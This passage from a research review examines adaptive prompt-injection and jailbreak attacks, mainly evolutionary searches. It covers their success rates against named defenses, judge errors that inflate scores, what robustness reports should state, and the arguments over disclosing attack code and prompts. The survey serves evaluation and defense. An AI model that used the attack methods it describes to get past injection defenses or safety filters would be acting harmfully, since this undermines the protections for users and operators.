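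The evolutionary search attacked eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks and an attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. The search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. The table covers seven of these defenses on two models. "Static" is the ASR of the benchmark's fixed injection, and "utility" measures how well the agent does its ordinary tasks. All figures are percentages.

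| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Utility on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
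| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B. Its designers reported an ASR of 2% on the benchmark's static attacks, and the search reached 96%.

Both prompting defenses in the table did badly against the search, which succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on every model except GPT-5 Mini. Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, against MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, even the static test gave little reason to trust Spotlighting, which lowered the ASR only from 30% to 28%. On GPT-5 Mini, the static test could not be used to compare defenses because the fixed injection failed even with no defense.

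The GPT-5 Mini results from Nasr and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness. Spotlighting cut the search's attack success rate on that model from 75% to 47%, or about 22 fewer successes across the 80 scenarios. They ran the search only once per scenario and believe results vary a lot between runs, so some of the drop may be due to chance. They also expect running several searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini too.

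The RPO result is the most relevant to evolved safety instructions, because RPO is also a defensive prompt found by search. Its designers optimized the prompt with gradients instead of evolution, against jailbreaks they had generated. On HarmBench, the reinforcement learning attack reached an ASR of 98% against RPO, and the gradient-based attack reached 96%. This doesn't prove that every optimized instruction would fail. Defensive Prompt Patch held up fairly well under adaptive attack on Llama 2, but it was not among the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

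The reinforcement learning attack also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform a different task from the assigned one with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. Nasr and colleagues compare the failures of the trained defenses to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. In that work, only training that kept re-optimizing the attacks gave meaningful robustness, but only to the kinds of attack it had used. This supports the basic idea of co-evolution, but it isn't evidence for any particular system.

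The benchmarks and attacks differed between defenses, so Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results as a ranking.

### People compared with the search

More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes to break 40 AgentDojo challenges. On the 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attempted, the search succeeded on 69% and the participants collectively on 100%.

The comparison favors the participants because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. The best of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded on 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. Still, the collective result is the relevant one for a company whose product thousands of people can probe.

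The contest also shows how much an ASR depends on whether it is calculated per submission or per challenge. On one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro and reasoning turned on, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defense and 0.4% worked with MELON. MELON therefore reduced the per-submission ASR by about 96%, but it didn't reduce the per-challenge ASR, because someone eventually got through. The per-submission ASR is also noisy. It rose on four of six models when Spotlighting was used, probably because people submitted different numbers of attempts and the scoring encouraged those who had already succeeded to keep submitting shorter versions.

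### Defenses that have held so far

Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL because the paper's attacks could not have worked against them in most of the scenarios. These defenses plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a new action. But they suit a limited set of tasks, because an agent that has to read an email and act on its contents can't plan everything beforehand.

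Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a program outside the model that checks each of the agent's actions against a list of permissions. A language model writes the list and can update it during the task. They used a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the agent and ran the whole experiment three times. The mean attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent. With Progent, it was 4.2% for the original injection and 2.6% when they rewrote the injection by hand to exploit Progent's design.

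The low figure for the adaptive attack is weaker evidence than it looks. An attack designed for a particular defense shouldn't do worse than a standard one, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their rewritten injection was less persuasive to the agent. They didn't test it on the agent without Progent, which would have settled this. One of the three task groups had an ASR of zero even with no defense, which lowers all the averages. Progent also reduced the agent's task success under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company develops security tools of this type, describe the result as a preliminary data point and not a proof.

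*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made over 20,000 attempts against nine configurations and eventually got past every defense that depended on the model's own behavior. The only defense that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts. A program can detect a known secret fairly easily, but detecting every dangerous instruction a model might write would be much harder.

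Models without added defenses have also become harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 66% of adaptive injections at the largest query budget.

The defenses that have held up best rely on checks in ordinary code, which an attacker's prompt can't override. An evolved safety instruction works only if the model follows it. The evidence for code-based defenses is still thin, but so far it gives operators more reason to rely on them than on any prompt wording.

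### How judge errors turn into successes

An adaptive test can also overstate an attack's success. Most jailbreak tests rely on a judge, and a search gives the judge many chances to count a failed attack as a success. AgentDojo instead uses a program to check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as harmful, and the target model refuses every request. With one try per request, the measured ASR is 2%. With 200 independent tries per request, the chance of at least one false success is

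$$1-(1-0.02)^{200}\approx 0.98.$$

A tester would therefore report an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The chance that at least one harmless answer has been wrongly scored as harmful exceeds 50% at the 35th try.

Real tries aren't independent. If the model gives the same refusal every time, the judge will probably reach the same verdict, and repetition adds little. But an evolutionary search can make the problem worse than the formula suggests, because a prompt that triggers a judge error gets a high score and becomes a parent, and its offspring are likely to trigger the same error.

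A defense search also favors candidates that the judge overrates, in this case instructions whose responses it wrongly labels safe. Defensive Prompt Patch may have benefited from this on Mistral, where the patch included an instruction to begin some replies with a phrase that the test counted as a refusal.

A second judge that is not used in the search can remove most of this error. If it also has a 2% error rate, makes mistakes unrelated to the first judge's, and reads only the response that the search selected, the false ASR in the example drops from 98% to about 2%. The drop is smaller when the two judges make the same mistakes, as judges often do.

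### How accurate the judges are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six widely used judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. The first set had 400 responses, including refusals. The second had 330 harder ones, in which the model hadn't refused but might not have helped either. Five of the judges used the same underlying language model, so differences between them came mainly from their methods. The sixth, HarmBench's classifier, is a separately trained model.

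The most accurate judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, reached 89.5% and 93.0%. Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. JailbreakBench's judge was right on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it marked as successful jailbreaks were.

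The researchers who proposed JADES also built the first set, which could have given it an advantage, but it won on the second set too. It still marked 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set as successes, and 3.9% in the second. At 3.9%, the chance of at least one false success would pass one half on the 18th independent try, so the 2% in the worked example is optimistic for these judges.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. Its researchers ran several attacks on four open models, used a version of StrongREJECT to pick out the responses that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. The labelers considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to fail on the same responses.

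The two studies can both be right, because their responses came from different stages of testing. Suppose 0.3% of a search's tries produce a harmful answer, and a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The judge is right about 99% of the time, yet only about 21% of the responses it flags are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked only at flagged responses, which is a hard test but a relevant one, because a search's reported successes come from this group. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which relies on a very large number of tries, had the highest ASR before correction for false successes and the lowest after.

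Judge errors can also make one model look safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that with one try per request, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so one gets an ASR of 46% and the other 60%.

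A judge's error rates can differ between models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had people check a judge's verdicts on three models. The judge wrongly flagged 0 of 100 harmless responses from Opus 4.7, 2 of 100 from GPT-5.5 and 4 of 87 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also missed 21 of 85 harmful responses from Gemini. At those rates, a true attack success rate of 50% on Gemini would be measured as about 40%.

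The crudest way to score a jailbreak is to count any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, as several experiments in earlier sections did. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this keyword matching with a language model judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. An attack that translates requests into less common languages had a mean ASR of 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by the model judge. They read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

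The gap for AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm behind several earlier results, was smaller but still large. Its ASR fell from 100% to 64% on Vicuna 7B and from 86% to 46% on Qwen3 8B. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check their model judge against independent human labels, so the lower figures are also inexact, but they suggest that ASRs based on refusal phrases are too high, including many reported for AutoDAN and for Sun and Karafili's searches.

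### Scoring harmless use alongside attacks

A system that refuses everything would get a perfect score in any of these tests. *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) presents an evolutionary testing framework designed to expose this. It draws on more than 128,000 attack prompts and 50,000 harmless ones, and scores each response from 0 to 100, where a high score always means a failure.

For an attack prompt, the score rises with how fully the agent complied and how harmful the response was, with a small addition if private data leaked. A clear refusal scores 5. For a harmless prompt, the framework subtracts a similar sum from 100, so a refusal scores 80.

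Pai and colleagues tested the scoring on two artificial agents:

| Agent | Score on attacks | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 4.5 | 79.9 |
| Always agrees | 69.1 | 7.7 |

An ordinary attack test would show only the first column, where the agent that always refuses looks excellent. The two columns should stay separate, because averaging them would give two useless agents mediocre scores of 42 and 38.

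The framework's scores also depend heavily on which model judges the responses. In a ten-step search against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the mean attack score was 79.8 when Gemini judged its own responses and 61.8 when a Qwen model judged them. The judge also guides the search, so the two runs tried different prompts. Each setup was run only once, so part of the 18-point gap may be due to chance. A company that compared two products using different judges could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in safety.

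### What a robustness report should state

A robustness score is hard to interpret without the following information.

- The attacker's access and knowledge. On Llama 3.3 70B, the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues had an ASR of 76% against MELON when it knew nothing about the defense, and 95% when it had a full description.
- The query budget. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to succeed with and the second had one. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites requests led another, DeepInception, by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five responses per request, it trailed by 16% to 66%. Part of that reversal came from giving the rewriting attack fewer starting points. As *Fair ASR* (2026) notes, using the same requests and the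 same judge does not give attacks equal resources.
- The number of independent runs. As Oved and colleagues found, the ranking of search methods can reverse when each method gets more runs.
- Success at several budgets. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for adaptive injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the ASR was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Any one of these numbers alone would give a misleading picture. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the ASR would reach 99% after a hundred, so some targets must be much harder than others.
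- Results on held-out attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that training on attacks gives brittle protection when the examples cover too few strategies. A defender tested only on the strategies it trained against would hide this weakness.
- A final judge that played no part in the search. Nguyen and colleagues used the same model to guide some attacks and to grade the results, which they disclose as a limitation. The report should also give the judge's error rates on each target model, because they can differ as much as they did in *AI Security Leaderboard*.
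- Over-refusal and lost usefulness. PIGuard was the filter that best resisted the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent's utility fell from 74% to 39%. An operator who saw only the ASR would probably choose it.

A report that finds a defense robust also needs evidence that the attack was working. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense against prompt injection, tested an adaptive attack whose reward stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defense, so the optimizer had no basis for selecting better attacks. The paper could have reported this as a very low adaptive ASR, but it doesn't count the result as evidence of robustness. Running the same attack on an undefended model first is a simple way to check that the attack works.

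Attack studies also need a baseline that repeats the unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat unmodified harmful requests 50 times each, with sampling randomness turned up, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success could have come from asking repeatedly.

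### Whether unlimited budgets overstate the risk

A reasonable objection to tests like those by Nasr and colleagues is that real attackers have limited resources. A company can also limit how fast someone sends requests and close suspicious accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

There is good evidence that attack budgets affect robustness scores. A limit of 150 queries raised the share of injections that Gemini 4 Argon resisted from 66% to 87%. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested an evolutionary attack on four models and found that limiting attempts made the stronger models considerably safer but had little effect on the weaker ones, which tended to fail early.

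The objection is less persuasive against the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues, because its budget was far from unlimited. Successful searches typically needed 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Few operators could set a query limit that low without affecting ordinary customers. Nasr and colleagues also reject the comparison with cryptography, where security rests on the attacker's limited computing power. Breaking a cipher can take more computation than anyone has, whereas an attacker can rent a few days of computing time.

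Several researchers have tried to build cost into the score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit to successes that took more queries, since an ordinary ASR treats a success on the first query and one on the last as equal. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average number of queries per request, $\bar b$, by the ASR to get the cost of one success, and then compares that cost with and without the defense:

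$$\hat c=\frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}},\qquad \text{robustness index}=\frac{\hat c_{\text{defended}}}{\hat c_{\text{undefended}}}.$$

The figures for PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro give a rough example, if we treat the published medians as averages. Without a defense, the search always succeeded, after about 13 queries. With PIGuard, it succeeded on 71% of scenarios, after about 46 queries. If every failed search used all 800 queries, each success took an average of about 373 queries, or 29 times as many as without PIGuard. If the attacker gave up at 200 queries and lost no successes, the average falls to about 128 queries, or 10 times as many. The index therefore depends heavily on when the attacker gives up. A curve of success rate against query budget avoids this problem because readers can choose the budget that fits their situation.

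The right budget also depends on where the attacker searches. Someone planning a prompt injection can practice on their own copy of the same product, then plant a single text for the victim's agent to read. An operator's limits do little to stop this, and the operator never sees the failed attempts. Other people can also reuse the results of a large search, such as the finished attack programs that Ma and colleagues developed.

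## What has been disclosed, and the arguments over disclosure

How much of an attack search other people can reuse depends on what its designers publish. They can publish up to five things: a general optimizer, an attack objective with its mutation and crossover operators, code configured to attack named models, the prompts the search evolved, and the results. These differ in who can use them and in how a provider, the company that runs the model, can respond once they are published.

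### Five things to publish

| Published item | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains | Can a provider patch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General optimizer | A search loop that still needs a fitness function | The same loop, for testing, defense searches and ordinary work | No. It contains nothing about any particular model. |
| Attack objective and operators | Most of the design work | A test that other groups can rebuild and adapt to a new defense | Only indirectly, by training against the attacks it tends to produce |
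| Configured code | A working attack that takes little expertise to run | A test to repeat on each new version of a model | Partly. Changes to the model may break the settings, and account limits may slow the search. |
| Evolved prompts | An attack to copy and paste | An exact failure to reproduce and fix | Yes, for those prompts and close variants |
| Results | A guide to weak models and strong methods | A reason to distrust a weak defense | There is nothing to patch. |

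GEPA is a general optimizer that anyone can get through DSPy. Shamsi and colleagues turned it toward attack by writing instructions for a judge, which serve as the optimizer's objective, and their paper prints those instructions in full. The finished attack programs that Ma and colleagues evolved are closer to configured code.

A provider that learns of one evolved prompt can block it, but an attacker can then run the search again on the patched system and find another. To stop the search from working, the provider has to fix whatever weakness the successful prompts all exploit.

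Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who benefits depends on what is released. A new insight helps skilled people who nearly reached it themselves, while code helps less skilled people, because skilled ones could rebuild it from the paper.

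Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Ten could devise an evolutionary attack unaided, 50 could build one from a paper, 300 could run finished code, and all 1,000 could paste in a prompt. Publishing the method adds 40 capable attackers, and publishing the code adds another 250. Publishing a working prompt equips everyone, but if the provider blocks it after a week, the 990 people who needed it get at most 6,930 person-days of use. If the code keeps working for a year, the 290 people who needed the paper or the code get up to 105,850. Code can therefore do more harm than a prompt, even though fewer people can run it. A published prompt for an open model has no such time limit, because the provider can't update copies people have already downloaded.

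### What researchers released and withheld

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their automated attack, but write that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous". They argue that without strong public tests, developers will deploy defenses that only look robust. They published their methods and findings with example prompts, some of them cut short. They also told the providers of the models used in the human contest about its purpose and scope. This notice did not necessarily include each successful attack, though several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

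Sun and Karafili say they promptly reported their findings to all the providers involved. Their paper includes its jailbreak templates and settings. At least one template was a reworded version of a text already circulating on blogs and forums, so publishing it probably helped attackers little.

Qi and colleagues released the code for both sides of DARWIN, their experiment configurations, and the trained classifier. An operator can use the classifier without having to train one, but an attacker can also download it and search for ways past it without query limits or monitoring. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles and could also detect them. When its designers filtered Grover's articles through the detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely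 available.

Shamsi and colleagues believe researchers need to study and disclose these vulnerabilities openly, but they call for "appropriate safeguards, access controls, and monitoring" when people use the techniques in practice. It is hard to see how access controls could apply to DSPy, which anyone can already download, but they could apply to the models. A provider can watch for customers who repeatedly rewrite a system prompt and send the same harmful requests, but it can't monitor someone who runs an open model privately.

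Yuan and colleagues concede that AgenticRed might make it easier to develop sophisticated jailbreaking systems. They nevertheless promise to release the code, the best evolved systems and a collection of failed prompts once a venue accepts the paper. They conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, but don't explain how they weighed them.

Five 2026 papers on other automated attacks withheld some material: *JailBound*, *ATTCK-R*, *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* and *ADVERSA*.

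| Paper | Published or released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| *JailBound* | code, aggregate results | attack records, prompts, model checkpoints |
| *ATTCK-R* | code, libraries of tactics, test protocol | harmful details in the released conversations |
| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | code, attack features, prompt templates | model responses, in an encrypted folder |
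| *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* | aggregate results, outline of the attack memory | harmful goals, successful prompts, responses |
| *ADVERSA* | general descriptions of what worked | exact prompts, which researchers may request, and details of two test objectives |

Some of these precautions protect more than others. Encrypting the responses keeps dangerous instructions from circulating for now, but someone with the templates may be able to get similar responses from any model that is still vulnerable. Withholding the prompts but releasing the code has much the same weakness, although the attacker must first run a new search.

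Researchers also disagree about whether releasing attack code is a risk. One question on a conference checklist is whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". *JailBound* answers yes and lists what it withholds. The answer "NA" is for papers that pose no such risk, and *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* chooses it because it will release only the algorithm's code and its data was already public. The question is about data and models, so a working attack program can fall outside it.

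The papers also differ on whether to notify providers. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* recommends reporting vulnerabilities in deployed systems to the affected providers before publicizing them. *ADVERSA* notified no provider, on the grounds that its successful attacks belonged to well-known categories. But a provider that knows about a category may still not have blocked a particular prompt, and a private report would have taken little effort.

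At least one report may have led to a fix that covers more than individual prompts. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a report sent to Anthropic, recommending that the company stop letting customers turn off a particular feature of its models. Claude Fable 5, released by June 9, 2026, was the first Anthropic model to enforce this. The paper appeared about three months later, in September. The researchers would like to believe their report played a part in the change, but they can't confirm it. They expect models from that generation onward to be mostly resistant to the attack in its current form.

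None of these researchers kept a whole search method secret, but that is partly a selection effect, because anyone who published nothing left no paper to read. In a well-known case of delayed release, which involved a language model rather than an attack, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that holding it back was futile.

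### What providers accept

Reporting an attack privately only helps if the provider has a way to receive the report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, run by developers, security organizations and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organizations, and three let reporters stay anonymous. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know the main developers had reporting channels.

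OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get the model to answer all five of the program's biology safety questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants must sign a nondisclosure agreement, which under the April terms covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

Those terms suit a person with one clever prompt better than a researcher with a search method. The main reward is for a single universal prompt, which is the easiest of the five items to patch. There is no separate reward for a method that could find many more, and because the NDA covers findings, the researcher may not be able to publish the method later.

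Anthropic has also run private bounties, including one that invited researchers to find universal jailbreaks in safety classifiers before deployment, when attackers could not yet exploit them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Its newer program for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing but requires no NDA. Researchers can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected providers.

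Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the exclusion also covers prompt injections and alignment issues, whereas Longpre and colleagues found three of Google's four categories of prompt attack in scope. Google wants people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found no way to describe a method rather than a single bad response, which makes the buttons nearly useless for reporting an attack search. Google says these problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

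They also report that Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both writers work with people who find jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better terms for researchers, but their quotations from the NDAs don't depend on their opinion.

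When an attack transfers between models, the finder has to tell each provider separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling out forms. Their open-source system, FLARE-AI, turns one submission into a report for every affected party. When it launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. It can send reports to CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University says the center's experts will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

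Providers also have no common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. In June 2026, an alleged cyberattack jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Security expert Katie Moussouris read the government's report and thought it showed the model working as intended (*The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic concluded that the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026).

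Anthropic then drafted a severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks with four parts: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain the technique. A technique gets the full score on the last part if it is already public or very easy to find, and it can get zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a technique can therefore raise its severity, and publishing configured code could raise it further by making the attack easier to carry out. But keeping a jailbreak secret may not make it much less severe if a public optimizer can find it in an afternoon.

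### Evidence of real misuse

People use jailbreaks to cause harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, to get help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their operations. They don't connect either case to an evolutionary search, and there appears to be no well-known documented case of real misuse involving one.

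This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A finished prompt doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it. To tell, a provider would have to examine the earlier queries, and if the search ran on an open model, those queries never reached a provider.

Many attackers may not need a search yet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. While such techniques still work, publishing a better search adds less danger than its attack success rate suggests. If providers fix the simple jailbreaks, searches will become more useful to attackers, so the absence of known misuse today is a poor guide to later risk.

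### The case for publishing

The re-tests by Nasr and colleagues are the best argument for openness. Without methods for running strong adaptive attacks, other groups could not have found out how weak most of the 12 defenses were. This supports publishing results and methods in enough detail to repeat the tests, but it doesn't require publishing prompts that work against deployed products.

A second argument is that attackers already have the main components of these methods. The evolutionary attack by Nasr and colleagues grew out of early results with AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind built to improve algorithms and other programs. In AgenticRed, the designer model added mutation and crossover to its attack systems without being asked. If a researcher leaves the operators out of a paper, a capable model may therefore be able to supply most of what is missing.

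The same example also gives some support to restraint in publishing. If the designer model learned this from published research, as Yuan and colleagues believe, later models may learn how to build attacks from today's papers.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept, with two limits, that publication does less harm if attackers would get the knowledge anyway. They argue that researchers should consider everyone who might misuse the work, not just the most capable attackers, who need the least help. Researchers should also disregard the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if everyone relied on that possibility, nobody would ever hold anything back. Instead, they should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

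Publishing also puts pressure on providers. Someone whose private report gets no response has few other ways to get a flaw fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that many jailbreakers publish on social media instead of signing an NDA. They don't recommend this for powerful jailbreaks, because attackers could use one before the provider fixes it. They favor the usual practice in computer security, a temporary embargo that gives the company time to fix the flaw before the researcher publishes. They would let NDAs keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait.

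### The case for restraint

An embargo works well for ordinary software flaws because someone can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it spreads automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed their views on openness from computer security without checking whether these conditions hold. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, though they deliberately leave out its other benefits, such as scientific progress.

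Some of the arguments over disclosure were written before jailbreaks became a research field, and jailbreaks are a mixed case for them. The provider of a hosted model controls the only copy, so a fix can reach every user at once, as with a website, but a lasting fix is hard to find. The provider of an open model might find a better defense and still have no way to install it on other people's computers.

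Configured code is the main concern because it helps people in the Goldilocks zone most. *ATTCK-R* releases its code and tactic libraries despite acknowledging that automation may help attackers. Coding agents are probably changing who falls into the Goldilocks zone. Someone who couldn't have built an attack from a paper in 2023 may now have an agent build it, unless the agent refuses. Withholding code therefore protects less than it used to, and publishing a detailed method is closer to publishing the code.

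*Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay by Rando on ICLR Blogposts, argues for restraint for a different reason, that most new jailbreak papers teach very little. Researchers already know that role-playing and encoded requests can defeat safety training, so another fictional scenario with a success rate five points higher reveals no new weakness. As evidence, Rando notes that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG attack rather than its slightly better successors. Changing an attack slightly to get past a patch isn't informative either, because researchers already know the patch left the underlying flaw in place. Rando thinks a worthwhile paper should break a system whose designers claim it is robust, reveal a new type of vulnerability, or examine a new kind of product.

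By this standard, the re-tests by Nasr and colleagues are clearly worth publishing because they overturned specific claims about named defenses. Another genetic algorithm with a slightly higher attack success rate on Llama 2 would not be. Rando's argument is about the value of the research, not its danger, but even a small risk needs some benefit to justify it. If similar attacks are already public, an incremental attack adds little risk but also does little to help defenders.

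Rando also lists replies from colleagues, who argue that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, that incremental papers train people who may later make larger discoveries, and that systems may be getting safer in practice. Rando largely accepts the point about training, but would still steer people toward more promising problems. Rando attributes most of the progress in safety to closed products with many components, which protect users but are harder for outsiders to study.

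### Whether the symmetry supports openness

The same optimizer can evolve an attack or a defense, which is a strong reason not to restrict general optimizers. A rule against distributing GEPA would take it away from people who want more accurate answers, testers, and anyone searching for defenses. It would hardly slow attackers, since a competent programmer could write the basic loop from a description.

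The argument is weaker for configured attack code, because an attacker needs only one working prompt from it, while a defender who runs it still has to design and test a fix.

Among defenders, independent researchers and small operators gain the most from a public release, and large providers gain the least because they employ people who could build such a search themselves. Independent researchers and small operators are also the most likely to lack access if researchers share code only with contacts at large companies. Releasing code on request to people who can show a legitimate purpose, as *ADVERSA* does with its prompts, is a reasonable compromise, but it takes work to run and someone has to decide who qualifies.

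The symmetry between jailbreaking and alignment gives almost no reason to publish prompts that still work against a deployed model. A private report gives the provider everything it needs to fix the flaw, while publication mainly enables more people to attack the model. The case for publishing is stronger after the fix, because other researchers can then use the prompts to check the original claims. Publishing results is much easier to justify, since an attack success rate reported with its query budget helps customers compare products without revealing an attack. A nondisclosure agreement that covers findings can keep these results from being published too.

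Publishing defenses also carries a risk, because attackers can practice on a published safety instruction or classifier. Nasr and colleagues still urge designers to release their defenses and make them easy to attack, so that weaknesses are found before anyone relies on the defenses. Keeping the MELON defense secret would not have protected it much, since their search usually got past it even without a description of how it worked.
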